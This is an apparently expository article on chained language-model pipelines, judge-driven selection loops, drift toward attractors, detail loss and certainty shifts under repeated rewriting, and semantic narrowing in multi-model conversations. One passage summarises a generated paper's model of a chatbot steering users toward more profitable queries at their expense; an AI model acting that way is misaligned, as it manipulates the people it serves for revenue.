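# Chained language-model pipelines and selection loops in AI-generated research

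## How a pipeline of language models passes text forward

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Researchers and companies connect several models in a pipeline, so that the text one model writes becomes the text the next one reads. In a research pipeline, one model might draft summaries of the literature, another might score them, and the drafts with the best scores might go back in as material for another round. The person who receives the finished note often hasn't seen any of the earlier steps.

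Much machine-written text now has no human reader. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on models that review other models, lists plans, drafts, tool calls, retrieved passages and rewrites among the text that automated workflows pass from step to step. Models also review this text because there is too much of it for people to review. Experts spent substantial effort annotating the paper's datasets, which cover only a few thousand outputs, as many as a working system can write in seconds.

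To learn from the finished note, readers need to know which claims come from the subject under study and which come from the pipeline's rewriting, scoring and reuse.

### One pass

A *pass* is one step of the pipeline, in which a model reads a prompt and writes text. The prompt contains instructions and any material added by the person or program running the pipeline, such as source documents or an earlier draft. The model keeps nothing between passes, so it can't use an earlier draft unless the next prompt includes it. A mistake carried into the next prompt looks like any other sentence there.

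Models also pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different draft each time. Without that randomness, asking one model for several drafts would be pointless.

A *seed* is the output of one pass that the program gives to the next pass as its starting material. (Programmers also use the word for the number that starts a random generator, which is a different thing.) The simplest arrangement of seeds is a plain chain. One model drafts, a second tightens the prose, a third adds an introduction, and whatever comes out of each step goes into the next. No drafts compete. If $q$ stands for the original instructions and $x_t$ for the text after pass $t$, then

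$$x_{t+1} \sim f_{t+1}(q, x_t),$$

where $f_{t+1}$ is the model that does the next pass and the sign $\sim$ means that its output is one random draw from the many it could write. Some chains leave out $q$ after the first step. The next model then has only $x_t$ to go on.

### Drafts, scores and seeds

A pipeline can generate several drafts from one prompt and keep only some of them. Another model, called a *judge*, scores or ranks the drafts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common judging formats. The judge can score each text on its own, say from 1 to 10, compare two texts and pick the better one, or rate a text against a reference answer. A reference answer helps on factual matters where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

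Open-ended writing has no answer key, so designers often break the score into a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the usual arithmetic. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, the judge answers true or false for each criterion, and the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[\text{criterion } k \text{ met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

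The denominator adds up the positive weights only, which leaves room for criteria that subtract points.

Coarse scores produce ties. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie. A program that selects the top four must choose among the six tied responses at random or by order of arrival rather than by quality. When the judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead, the share of tied pairs fell in all eight setups that Zhang and colleagues compared, but the finer ratings were not consistently more accurate.

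After the scoring, the program keeps only the top few drafts and pastes them into a new prompt with an instruction such as "improve on these" or "combine the best parts". The models then write a new batch, and the judge scores it. A cycle like this, in which the outputs a judge picks seed the next round, is a *selection loop*. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the scores stop rising.

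A selection loop is *closed* if it receives no new information from outside the models. The cleanest way to open one is to run code. If the drafts are programs, the pipeline can execute them, and a program that crashes has failed however highly the judge rated it. Some automated research already uses a check of this sort. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and scored the results on public benchmarks. A laboratory measurement can also open a loop, as can a person who reads the drafts and knows the subject. This matters because language models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* notes from earlier research. A prose research note usually contains nothing to execute, so a loop that writes prose stays closed unless someone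 adds an outside check.

### Twenty drafts, five rounds

The following example is invented. Nobody ran it, and its only use is to have one set of numbers to think with.

Three models, A, B and C, receive the same brief and together write 20 drafts of a research note. A fourth model, D, scores every draft from 0 to 10. The program keeps the 4 highest-scoring drafts and puts their full text into the prompt for the next 20 drafts. This runs for 5 rounds, and the top-scoring draft of the fifth round is the result. The loop is closed, meaning that nobody adds a source, does a calculation or reads a draft between rounds.

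The pipeline produces 100 drafts. Sixteen serve as seeds, one is the final output, and the other 83 are lost unless someone keeps a *trace log*, the full record of what the pipeline produced, including what it discarded. Each writer sees all 4 seeds from the previous round, so a sentence in just one seed reaches every writer in the next round.

*Drift* is a change in content or style that accumulates over passes without anyone intending it. For example, the notes of round five may sound much more confident than those of round one, though no prompt asked for confidence. An *attractor* is a kind of text toward which repeated passes tend, whatever the starting text. The confident note would be an attractor if the loop ended in that sort of note whatever the first drafts looked like. A *confabulation* (many papers say "hallucination") is a fluent statement, figure or citation that a model produces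 without support, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. An *artefact* is an apparent finding that comes from the pipeline itself and not from the subject. For example, the winning note may report that specialists agree on some point because a seed in round two asserted it and later drafts copied it.

Model D's ratings are partly random, so the draft it scores highest out of 20 probably has a score above its true quality. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. The four models may also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. If they do, they have *correlated errors*, and D's approval of a claim by A is weaker evidence than it looks.

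A designer can set aside a *held-out test*, which the loop has no access to and which plays no part in choosing what survives. In this example, a librarian could check every figure in the winning note after round five. If the designer sends the librarian's corrections back for a sixth round, the check becomes part of the loop, and the designer needs a new held-out test.

### What the next model receives

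The invented loop passes on the full text of its seeds. This preserves everything, including errors, and makes prompts long. Passing on a summary instead makes prompts shorter, but later models don't see what the summarising model left out. A pipeline can also keep shared notes in a file that each model reads and edits in turn.

Mitra and Ulukus (2026), in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, combined summary and notes in a plain chain. They call one model, GPT-5-mini, several times in a row on a question about a long document. Every call starts fresh, with the original question and the whole document, and without the conversation of the calls before it. In its place comes a state with four parts,

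$$s_r = (B_r, A_r, H_r, E_r).$$

$B_r$ is the "blackboard", a short page with the current best answer, verified facts, assumptions, contradictions and open questions. $A_r$ is a set of working files. $H_r$ holds summaries of earlier calls, and $E_r$ is an optional excerpt of recent raw work, which the prompt includes with an instruction not to treat it as authoritative. The complete record of each call goes to disk. The program does not put that record into the prompt, but the model may open it in a later call if the summary looks thin or contradictory.

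Each call ends in a final answer or in a handoff. The handoff consists of a summary, an updated blackboard and one concrete next action, with a reason why that action could change, verify or falsify the answer. For a counting question, the first call might make a table with a row for each candidate event, the second might correct the rows, and the third might count them. (Mitra and Ulukus call these files "artifacts", which has nothing to do with artefacts in the sense above.)

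They compared the chain with a single call of the same model on four tests of long-document reading:

| Test | Correct, one call | Correct, chain | Average calls in chain | Cost per task, US dollars (one call / chain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 87% | 92% | 1.8 | 0.11 / 0.21 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | 2.7 | 0.13 / 0.32 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | 2.4 | 0.12 / 0.29 |
| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | 3.4 | 0.14 / 0.44 |

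The average gain is 13.75 percentage points. It is smallest on RULER, where finding one passage is often enough to answer the question, and largest on OOLONG-real, where the model must add up many small observations. The chain also costs about two and a half times as much as the single call. Mitra and Ulukus did not give the single call the same budget in this version of the work, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the handoffs.

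Mitra and Ulukus also warn that if the first call writes a flawed definition of an event, later calls may preserve the flaw instead of correcting it. Their instructions make this more likely, because the first call must choose the structure of the files and every later call must keep it unless it writes a replacement and explains why the old one failed. Yet each call starts fresh in order to catch this kind of mistake, since a model tends to keep relying on a conclusion it has written down, while a new call can read that conclusion as somebody else's work. The same file can therefore expose an early error or entrench it, and accuracy on final answers does not distinguish between these effects. They also warn of the opposite danger, that a later call may ignore a good file and start again from a worse position.

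### Why people generate many drafts and keep few

Selection can help because a good draft is more likely to appear among several than in a single attempt. If each draft has a probability $p$ of being good, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ drafts is good is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, that is 64%, against 5% for a single draft. Selection helps only if someone or something can identify the good draft, which is usually easier than producing one. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Answers improved when the judge picked the best of several, when the models revised under the judge's guidance, and when the judge steered a search that keeps a few promising partial answers. The improvement varied by method.

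In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), the essayist Gwern calls this method "generate-rank-select" and reports that models had finally become good enough for a person to curate good material from their output, and that they were becoming useful for nonfiction too. The colophon of *Elegy in a Craneyard* (2026), a poem about the container cranes of Oakland's port, records a run much like the invented example. Several models first researched the port, and Gwern merged the results into a list of names and technical terms. Each model was then to write 20 candidate poems, criticise and revise each one at least three times, rate it from one to five stars, and print its top five. After several iterations, the models wrote hybrids from the pooled drafts, and each delivered one final poem. Claude chose among these, although it had written one of them, because the models seemed on average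 to rank its poems highest. Gwern started to read the poem in earnest and edit it by hand only after that choice.

*‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* documents an earlier project in which Gwern pooled 18 completions of a William Empson poem from four models and asked each model to rate them. Gwern was inclined to pick one about a housemaid, which the models also favoured, until Kimi K2 argued at length for a different one that Gemini had written. After reading the argument, Gwern and most of the other models agreed. Gwern considers Kimi K2 a weak model in general but still relies on it for criticism, which is a fair reason to use different models for writing and judging. For a poem, no measurement can settle whether Kimi K2 was right or just persuasive.

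Selection can add value even if the models know no more at the end than at the start. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay by Gwern mostly about images, measures this contribution by counting choices. Picking one image out of four adds at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, and five to ten rounds of picking add less than 20. Gwern puts one carefully made illustration at under 65 bits in total, against under 10 for the first result of a short prompt. By the same count, choosing 4 drafts out of 20 adds at most 12.2 bits, and the whole invented loop adds at most about 53. These figures are upper limits on how much the choices can shape the result, not measures of quality. It also matters who chooses, because a person's picks add something the person knows, while Model D's picks reflect what was already in its training and scoring instructions.

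A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the limit exact. Let $W$ be the facts under study, $D$ everything the loop starts with, including the models themselves, and $Y$ the final note. If $W$ can reach $Y$ only through $D$, then

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A closed loop cannot end up with more information about the world than it began with. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, which concerns the training of new models on the output of old ones, Gwern accepts the theorem and denies that it settles much. No model extracts everything its data contain, so more computation can still bring out more. The moves of a strong chess program contain nothing that the rules of chess do not already imply, and they are well worth having. The argument carries over to research notes up to a point: 20 drafts may well bring out a connection between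 known facts that one draft would miss, but they cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

Others want to apply the recipe to whole research papers. In *The Abductive Frontier*, dhealy describes an automated research assistant called Liz Lemma, which reads papers and writes new ones. From some reading and a theme, chatbots whose incentives differ from those of their users, it produced four complete papers in about half an hour. In one paper's model, a chatbot steers its user toward a more profitable query when $0 < \Delta V < w\,\Delta B$, where $\Delta V$ is what the user loses, $\Delta B$ is the extra revenue, and $w$ is the weight the system puts on revenue. Someone has to read the paper to find out whether that result is true or useful, and papers that take minutes to write soon accumulate faster than people can read them.

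A version of the essay on a forum about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, applies the same assistant to alignment research and suggests a way to sort the output. Voters pick winners among the generated papers, an annotator comments on each winner, the winners are revised, and a committee approves the result. The essay acknowledges that the papers contain assumptions that fail and conclusions that do not follow. It claims only that they have positive expected value, as work that might otherwise go undone. That modest claim is plausible if a reader can discard a bad paper quickly. The voters, annotators and committee could be people or models, but the essay calls for a person somewhere in the process for now. If models filled all these roles and the process had no outside input, it would be a closed loop like the invented one, with papers in place of notes.

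## What repeated rewriting does to a text

In a plain chain, where no drafts compete, any change to the text must come from the rewriting. Psychologists have studied people with the same arrangement, called a *transmission chain*, since Frederic Bartlett's work of 1932. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version without seeing the original, and so on, as in the game of telephone.

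To run a chain, researchers repeat one instruction, giving each language-model call only the latest version of the text, and then compare later versions with the original. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated short texts into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there had been an explosion, though each version still read like a news item.

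### How many details survive

Suppose each pass keeps any given detail with probability $r$, independently of the others. After $t$ passes, the expected share of details left is $r^t$. With $r = 0.95$, that is about 60% after 10 passes, 36% after 20 and 0.6% after 100. Someone comparing two consecutive drafts may well miss the loss of one detail in twenty, but ten passes at that rate remove about 40% of the details on average.

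Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured how many details an article loses when a model relays it repeatedly. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, such as names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the article through 100 passes. They repeated this chain 100 times at the default temperature of 1. Temperature sets how much chance goes into the choice of words, and near 0 the model almost always takes the likeliest word. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived.

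A constant rate does not fit this result. The count had already fallen to about nine after 20 passes, which works out at just under 95% retention per pass. At that rate, 100 passes would have left about a tenth of one detail. Instead the count stayed near nine for the remaining 80 passes. The reason is that some kinds of detail are far more fragile than others:

| Kind of detail | Share left after 100 passes | Passes until half are gone |
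|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | more than 100 |
| Organisation name | 50% | more than 100 |
| Dates, vote count | 30–35% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each detail has its own chance $r_i$ of surviving a pass, so the expected number left after $t$ passes is $\sum_i r_i^t$. The fragile details disappear in the first few passes, leaving mostly durable ones. Details don't disappear independently, either. If a model cuts the sentence about a councilman who voted against the plan, it also cuts his name, his warning about costs and the figure he cited. The text also shrank to about 50 words, which left little to trim.

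The 34% figure does not predict results for other pipelines, because the instruction to share "the important parts" encouraged the model to cut. The order of the losses matters more, since sums of money lasted much longer than the hedges and quotations that a reader would need to judge how far to trust them. Ghafouri and Ferrara then had the model rewrite the last version for a human reader, but this restored none of the missing details because they were no longer in its prompt.

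### Chains of translations

A translation should keep everything in the original, so the translation chains run by Mohamed and colleagues are a stricter test. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to translate them back and forth. After each round trip, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the text into small claims and checked what share of them the original supported.

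On the news articles, factuality scores fell much faster through Thai than through French. Llama's average slope was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai, and Mistral's were −0.007 and −0.038. These figures are useful for comparing chains but cannot be the loss per round trip, since 100 losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models saw less Thai than French in training, which would make the Thai step more prone to error.

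They also randomly chose which of the two models did each translation. The slopes were then −0.007 for French and −0.035 for Thai, close to those of Mistral working alone. A strong model can tidy the prose of a damaged text, but it cannot recover the lost content. The weakest model in a pipeline may therefore limit the quality of the output even if it does only half the work.

Longer translation routes were worse. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning to English, the factuality score was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Nearly all the factual content was therefore lost within the first ten rounds, or 50 translations. In a shorter route, adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, slightly raised the score after ten rounds, from 0.063 to 0.075. But when the models only rephrased 30 news articles in English, the three-model chain lost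 the most, so the number of models alone does not predict the damage.

All three models are small and dated by the standards of 2026, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The lorry story is therefore probably a poor guide to how a leading model would handle the same task.

### How certain the text sounds

Newer models still change how firmly a text makes its claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each paraphrase or its source sounded more certain. People agree only weakly on such comparisons, but GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated better with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34).

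After one pass, between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases differed in certainty from the source, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Belem and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own output five times. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first pass, but in the radiology sentences the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words, so the models had more hedging left to remove after the first pass, though this may not be the whole explanation.

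*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, followed 600 BBC articles through 12 round-trip translations in 17 set-ups with different languages, models and orders of steps. Hedges such as "may" became less common. Factive expressions, which present what follows as true (such as "found that"), became more common, as did evidential ones, which point to a source of knowledge. The prose also became more formal, with more abstract nouns and fewer active verbs. Passive sentences that use "by" to name who did something declined more than other passives, which makes responsibility harder to trace.

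Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated rewriting made hedged versions of a text more assertive and assertive versions less so. They wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but very different degrees of confidence. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 passes, all were close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

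These results are compatible if rewriting by models tends to move text toward a middling level of confidence, because heavily hedged radiology sentences start below that level and would become more confident. This does not fully explain the results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also made about 20% of the already confident scientific sentences more certain. A research note contains a lot of careful language, so rewriting will probably make it more confident.

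### Objections, feelings and the last pass

Ghafouri and Ferrara applied the same relay instruction to a balanced text about data privacy that attributed three views to the people who held them. After 100 passes, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts that still acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Later versions tended to present a framework with "pillars" or "dimensions", often as a numbered list, instead of people who disagree. They did not push the reader much toward any one side.

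When texts presented four arguments about a housing or free-speech dispute together, the two stronger arguments kept 25% of their marked content after rewriting and the two weaker ones kept 14%. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its content when it appeared alone and 14% when it appeared with three other arguments. Arguments for and against each policy survived about equally, so the losses did not favor a political side. Across all eight arguments, however, the difference between how much content the weak and strong ones lost when presented with others was not statistically reliable. In research, a minor but valid objection could plausibly disappear because it appears beside a bigger one.

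Of the chains that began with an anxious post about changing jobs, 96% still ended in an anxious text after 100 identical passes. The model then rewrote these texts once more, this time for a human reader, and only 27% remained anxious, while more than half had become hopeful. Someone who tests a pipeline's inner steps but not the step that writes the finished note could therefore miss the largest change.

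Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave originals and final versions to human readers, about 200 for each kind of text. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The second group also rated their article as less informative, so they noticed that something was missing. Readers of the sweetener texts, however, found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged (4.42 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale) or assertive (4.31 against 3.42).

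### Measuring an attractor

If texts drift toward the same middling tone from both directions, that tone is an attractor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure attractors. They ran six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o-mini, in chains of 50 passes. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran each chain five times under each of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

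Let $p_0$ be the starting text's score on one of these measures and $p_{50}$ its score after 50 passes. Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line through all the chains of one model and instruction:

$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0.$$

If another 50 passes follow the same rule, the score after $k$ blocks of 50 is

$$p_{50k} = \ell + s^k (p_0 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \frac{I}{1-s}.$$

When $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks toward zero and the score approaches $\ell$, the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. In an invented example, reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with $I = 6$ and $s = 0.5$. The attractor is then at 12 years, and a text that starts at 20 reaches 16 after 50 passes and 14 after 100. If $s$ were 0, the starting text would have no influence on the expected score after the first 50 passes.

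Every combination of model, instruction and measure had an attractor in this sense. The attractors were strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four measures and quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer.

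A straight-line fit always yields a single attractor, which can be misleading. With the two Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two clusters, and a single fitted attractor may fall between them, where there are few texts. Perez and colleagues found that a fit to the first 10 passes predicted the fiftieth fairly well, but they judged this by eye.

Testing a model on one pass is also not enough to choose it for a long chain. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine passes Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. The chains in which models took inspiration from a text or continued it most resemble pipelines where models exchange ideas freely, and in these chains the meaning itself can narrow.

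### Why the starting text can stop mattering

If the model and instruction stay fixed, the next version of a text depends on the current version and on chance, and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call this a Markov process. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that one pass turns text $x$ into text $y$. A spread of probabilities $\pi$ over texts is *stationary* if one more pass leaves it unchanged:

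$$\pi(y) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,P(x,y).$$

The stationary distribution depends on $P$, and so on the model and its instruction. A chain doesn't necessarily approach this distribution from every starting text, but it does if each pass has at least probability $\varepsilon > 0$ of ignoring its input and drawing from one fixed pool of texts. In that case, after $t$ passes, the probability of any outcome differs by at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ between two chains with different starting texts. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 60% after 10 passes and 0.6% after 100, by the same arithmetic as in the retention example.

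Real chains do not necessarily lose all trace of their starting text. A model that copied its input word for word would also be a Markov process, and every text would be stationary for it. At temperature 0, the starting text determines the chain's whole path, so different starting texts may end at different points. In *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation*, Kopanov observed both texts that settled at a fixed point and texts that kept drifting. Even the sweetener texts kept a faint trace of their origins after 100 passes, with average scores of 4.54 for those that began assertive and 4.29 for those that began hedged.

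Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, for one kind of chain, the end point is the learners' own prior, meaning what they believed before they saw any data. Their learners work as follows. Each one receives data $d$ from the learner before and updates its prior $p(h)$ over hypotheses $h$ by Bayes' rule, so that $p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$. It draws one hypothesis at random from the result, and then produces new data from that hypothesis for the next learner. To see why the prior is stationary, suppose that a learner's hypothesis $h$ already follows the prior. The next learner's hypothesis $h'$ then has probability

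$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\,p(h' \mid d) = p(h').$$

An invented example shows how fast a chain of learners can lose the truth. Every learner starts out 80% confident in hypothesis A over hypothesis B, and each passes on a single report, which matches its own hypothesis 90% of the time. Suppose that B is true and the first learner knows it. After one handoff, the chance that the next learner holds A is 37%. After five handoffs it is 77%, and after ten it is within half a percentage point of 80%. No learner reasoned badly, but with only one noisy report per handoff, the chain soon returned to the prior. More reports per handoff would slow the convergence.

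Something similar happens with people. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Whatever the starting relation, the answers formed a rising straight line within one to four generations.

A language model may break several of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that learners draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability, but a model at low temperature takes the most likely option. Even in the case of A and B, always picking the more probable hypothesis changes the final split from 80–20 to 50–50. The proof also assumes that all learners share the same prior and interpret data in the same way, which may not hold for a chain of different models. Finally, each learner has to rebuild its data from a hypothesis, whereas a model rephrasing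 a sentence can copy most of the words.

A model may not have a single prior to converge to, since Perez and colleagues found that changing the instruction alone could move an attractor. They avoid the notion of a prior for language models altogether. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to elicit models' priors, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work in which learners that do not follow Bayes' rule behave much like Bayesian ones, because they too learn and reproduce imperfectly. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that a long chain will drift toward the model's habits, but it doesn't prove that any given chain will do so or establish how soon.

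### What slows the drift

Stricter instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues added three to their basic prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over the five models. For rewrites in the style of a newspaper, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The third instruction roughly balanced the remaining errors, so that models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. These figures are for a single pass. Over a long chain, balanced errors should cause less drift in one direction, but they may not cancel within a particular sentence.

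In a test with Llama on 30 news articles, Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that a more detailed translation prompt preserved more facts over repeated round trips.

The evidence on temperature conflicts. In French round trips with Llama, Mohamed and colleagues found the steepest loss of facts at temperature 1. Close to 0, factuality dipped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. But when Belem and colleagues set the temperature to 0, changes in certainty became more common, by 9% to 20% depending on the model, and most of the extra changes made claims firmer. This is probably because a low temperature reduces random variation but not a model's consistent tendencies. A model that is more likely to write "is" than "may" will write "is" more consistently at temperature 0. Low temperature therefore suits a chain that must preserve names and figures, but it does not protect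 hedges. Stable output can also be wrong, because a false statement can persist through later rewrites.

Using a larger model does not reliably prevent changes in certainty either. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8% of them, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7%. On radiology paraphrases, their rates were nearly equal, at 29.1% and 27.4%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest on news.

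The mathematics suggests a different remedy, putting the original source into every prompt. In all the chains above, each model saw only the latest version, so any detail that one pass dropped was permanently lost. If every pass also receives the source, as in the chained calls of Mitra and Ulukus, then $P$ depends on the source, and so does any distribution the chain settles into. A later pass can then restore a lost hedge or correct a wrong sum, provided the model consults the source instead of just polishing the draft.

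## Why exchanges between models narrow in meaning

Most of the chains in the last section were instructed to preserve a text, so unsurprisingly they added little to it. In an exchange, several models send each other messages, and each can change the subject. A designer may hope that the conversation will produce ideas that no single draft contained. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, measured how widely such conversations range in meaning without outside input.

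This narrowing has been called *semantic collapse*. The models keep using new words, but the meaning of the conversation soon stops moving away from where it began. This happens without retraining, so it differs from the collapse that can follow when developers train new models on generated text.

### Three models with nothing to discuss

In the standard set-up, three copies of one model talk for up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt gives each copy a name and places it in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules", where it may do anything. The copies have no topic, task or reward. They speak in random order, and the others can reply. Each message is limited to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Each copy receives the recent conversation, plus older passages that the program retrieves from its history. The conversation is therefore a closed loop, but it has no judge.

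Kong and colleagues ran the set-up three times with each of five models, two of them recent (Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three older (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini), which makes 15 runs. They cut each run into intervals of ten rounds and used a separate program to turn the text of each interval into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

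$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

and the distance is $1-\cos(a,b)$, which is 0 for lists that point the same way and 1 for lists at right angles.

Let $U_t$ be the set of different words in interval $t$, and $e_{i,t}$ the embedding of interval $t$ in run $i$. The three main measures are

$$L_t = \lvert U_1 \cup \dots \cup U_t \rvert, \qquad W_{i,t} = 1-\cos(e_{i,t}, e_{i,1}), \qquad C_{ij,t} = 1-\cos(e_{i,t}, e_{j,t}).$$

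$L_t$ is the vocabulary so far, $W_{i,t}$ is how far a run has moved from its own start, and $C_{ij,t}$, averaged over pairs of runs, is how far apart the runs are at the same moment.

None of these shows how varied the talk is within one stretch, so Kong and colleagues added the Vendi score. It takes $m$ pieces of text, makes a table of the similarities between them, and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, scaled to add up to 1. The score is

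$$V = \frac{1}{m}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

For ten pieces, $V$ ranges from 0.1, when they are all the same and count as one piece, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

### Plenty of new words

Vocabulary grew throughout the runs, but meaning changed much less. After 500 rounds, an average run had used 3,572 different words, and it was still adding 0.7 new words per 100 in the last 200 rounds. The average distance in meaning between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192, and it had practically stopped growing in the second half of the runs.

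To check that the distances reflect meaning, Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances. The ratings had rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with the distances, so pairs with larger distances tended to read as less similar, at least to other models.

The measured distance also depends on how much text is compared. An interval contains thousands of words, and a summary of that much text varies less than single messages do. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages from four models, the 92nd message was 0.458 away from the first. The figure of 0.192 therefore does not measure how repetitive models are in general.

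A distance that levels off is also weak evidence of narrowing. Texts drawn at random from a library would stay at about the same distance from the first one, even though the library never shrank. Better evidence comes from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. By this measure, an interval covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100. The decline appeared in all 60 versions of the analysis. The Vendi score also fell, but only from 0.716 to 0.696, or from 7.2 to 7.0 effectively different pieces out of ten. The conversations did narrow, but "collapse" is a strong word for what was mostly stagnation.

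### Compared with Reddit

Interpreting the models' low scores requires a human baseline. Kong and colleagues took six open questions that users had answered on a Reddit forum, gave them to groups of three models, and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion, this time in windows of 200 tokens. The average distance from the first window was 0.507 for the human discussions and 0.367 for the models', and the human average was higher for all six questions. The gap was wider on the Vendi score, at 0.562 for people and 0.249 for the models, or about eleven effectively different pieces out of twenty compared with five.

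Such a thread has many contributors with different experiences, and many of them answer without reading the other replies. Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, which reduced the gap in distance only slightly, to 0.126. But the model groups always had three members, so the adjustment relies heavily on the assumed relationship between group size and distance. The comparison shows that three copies of a model do not replace a large group of people. It remains unknown whether three people in a room for the same length of time would have done better.

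### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, usually in three runs of 200 rounds for each model. The table lists the effects that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Where they tried several settings, a model counts as affected if at least one setting had an effect.

| Change | Distance from own start | Distance between runs |
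|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 2 | Lower in 1 of 4 models | Lower in 2 of 4 |
| Longer replies | No clear change | Lower in 3 of 4 |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | No clear change | Lower |
| No long-term memory | No clear change | Lower |
| More varied retrieval from memory | No clear change | Lower in 2 of 4 |
| Other prompts and personas | Lower in 2 of 4 | Lower in 4 of 4 |
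| Three different models in one group | No clear change | Lower |
| Models with fewer safety limits | No clear change | Lower in 1 of 2 |
| Steering against flattery | No clear change | No clear change |
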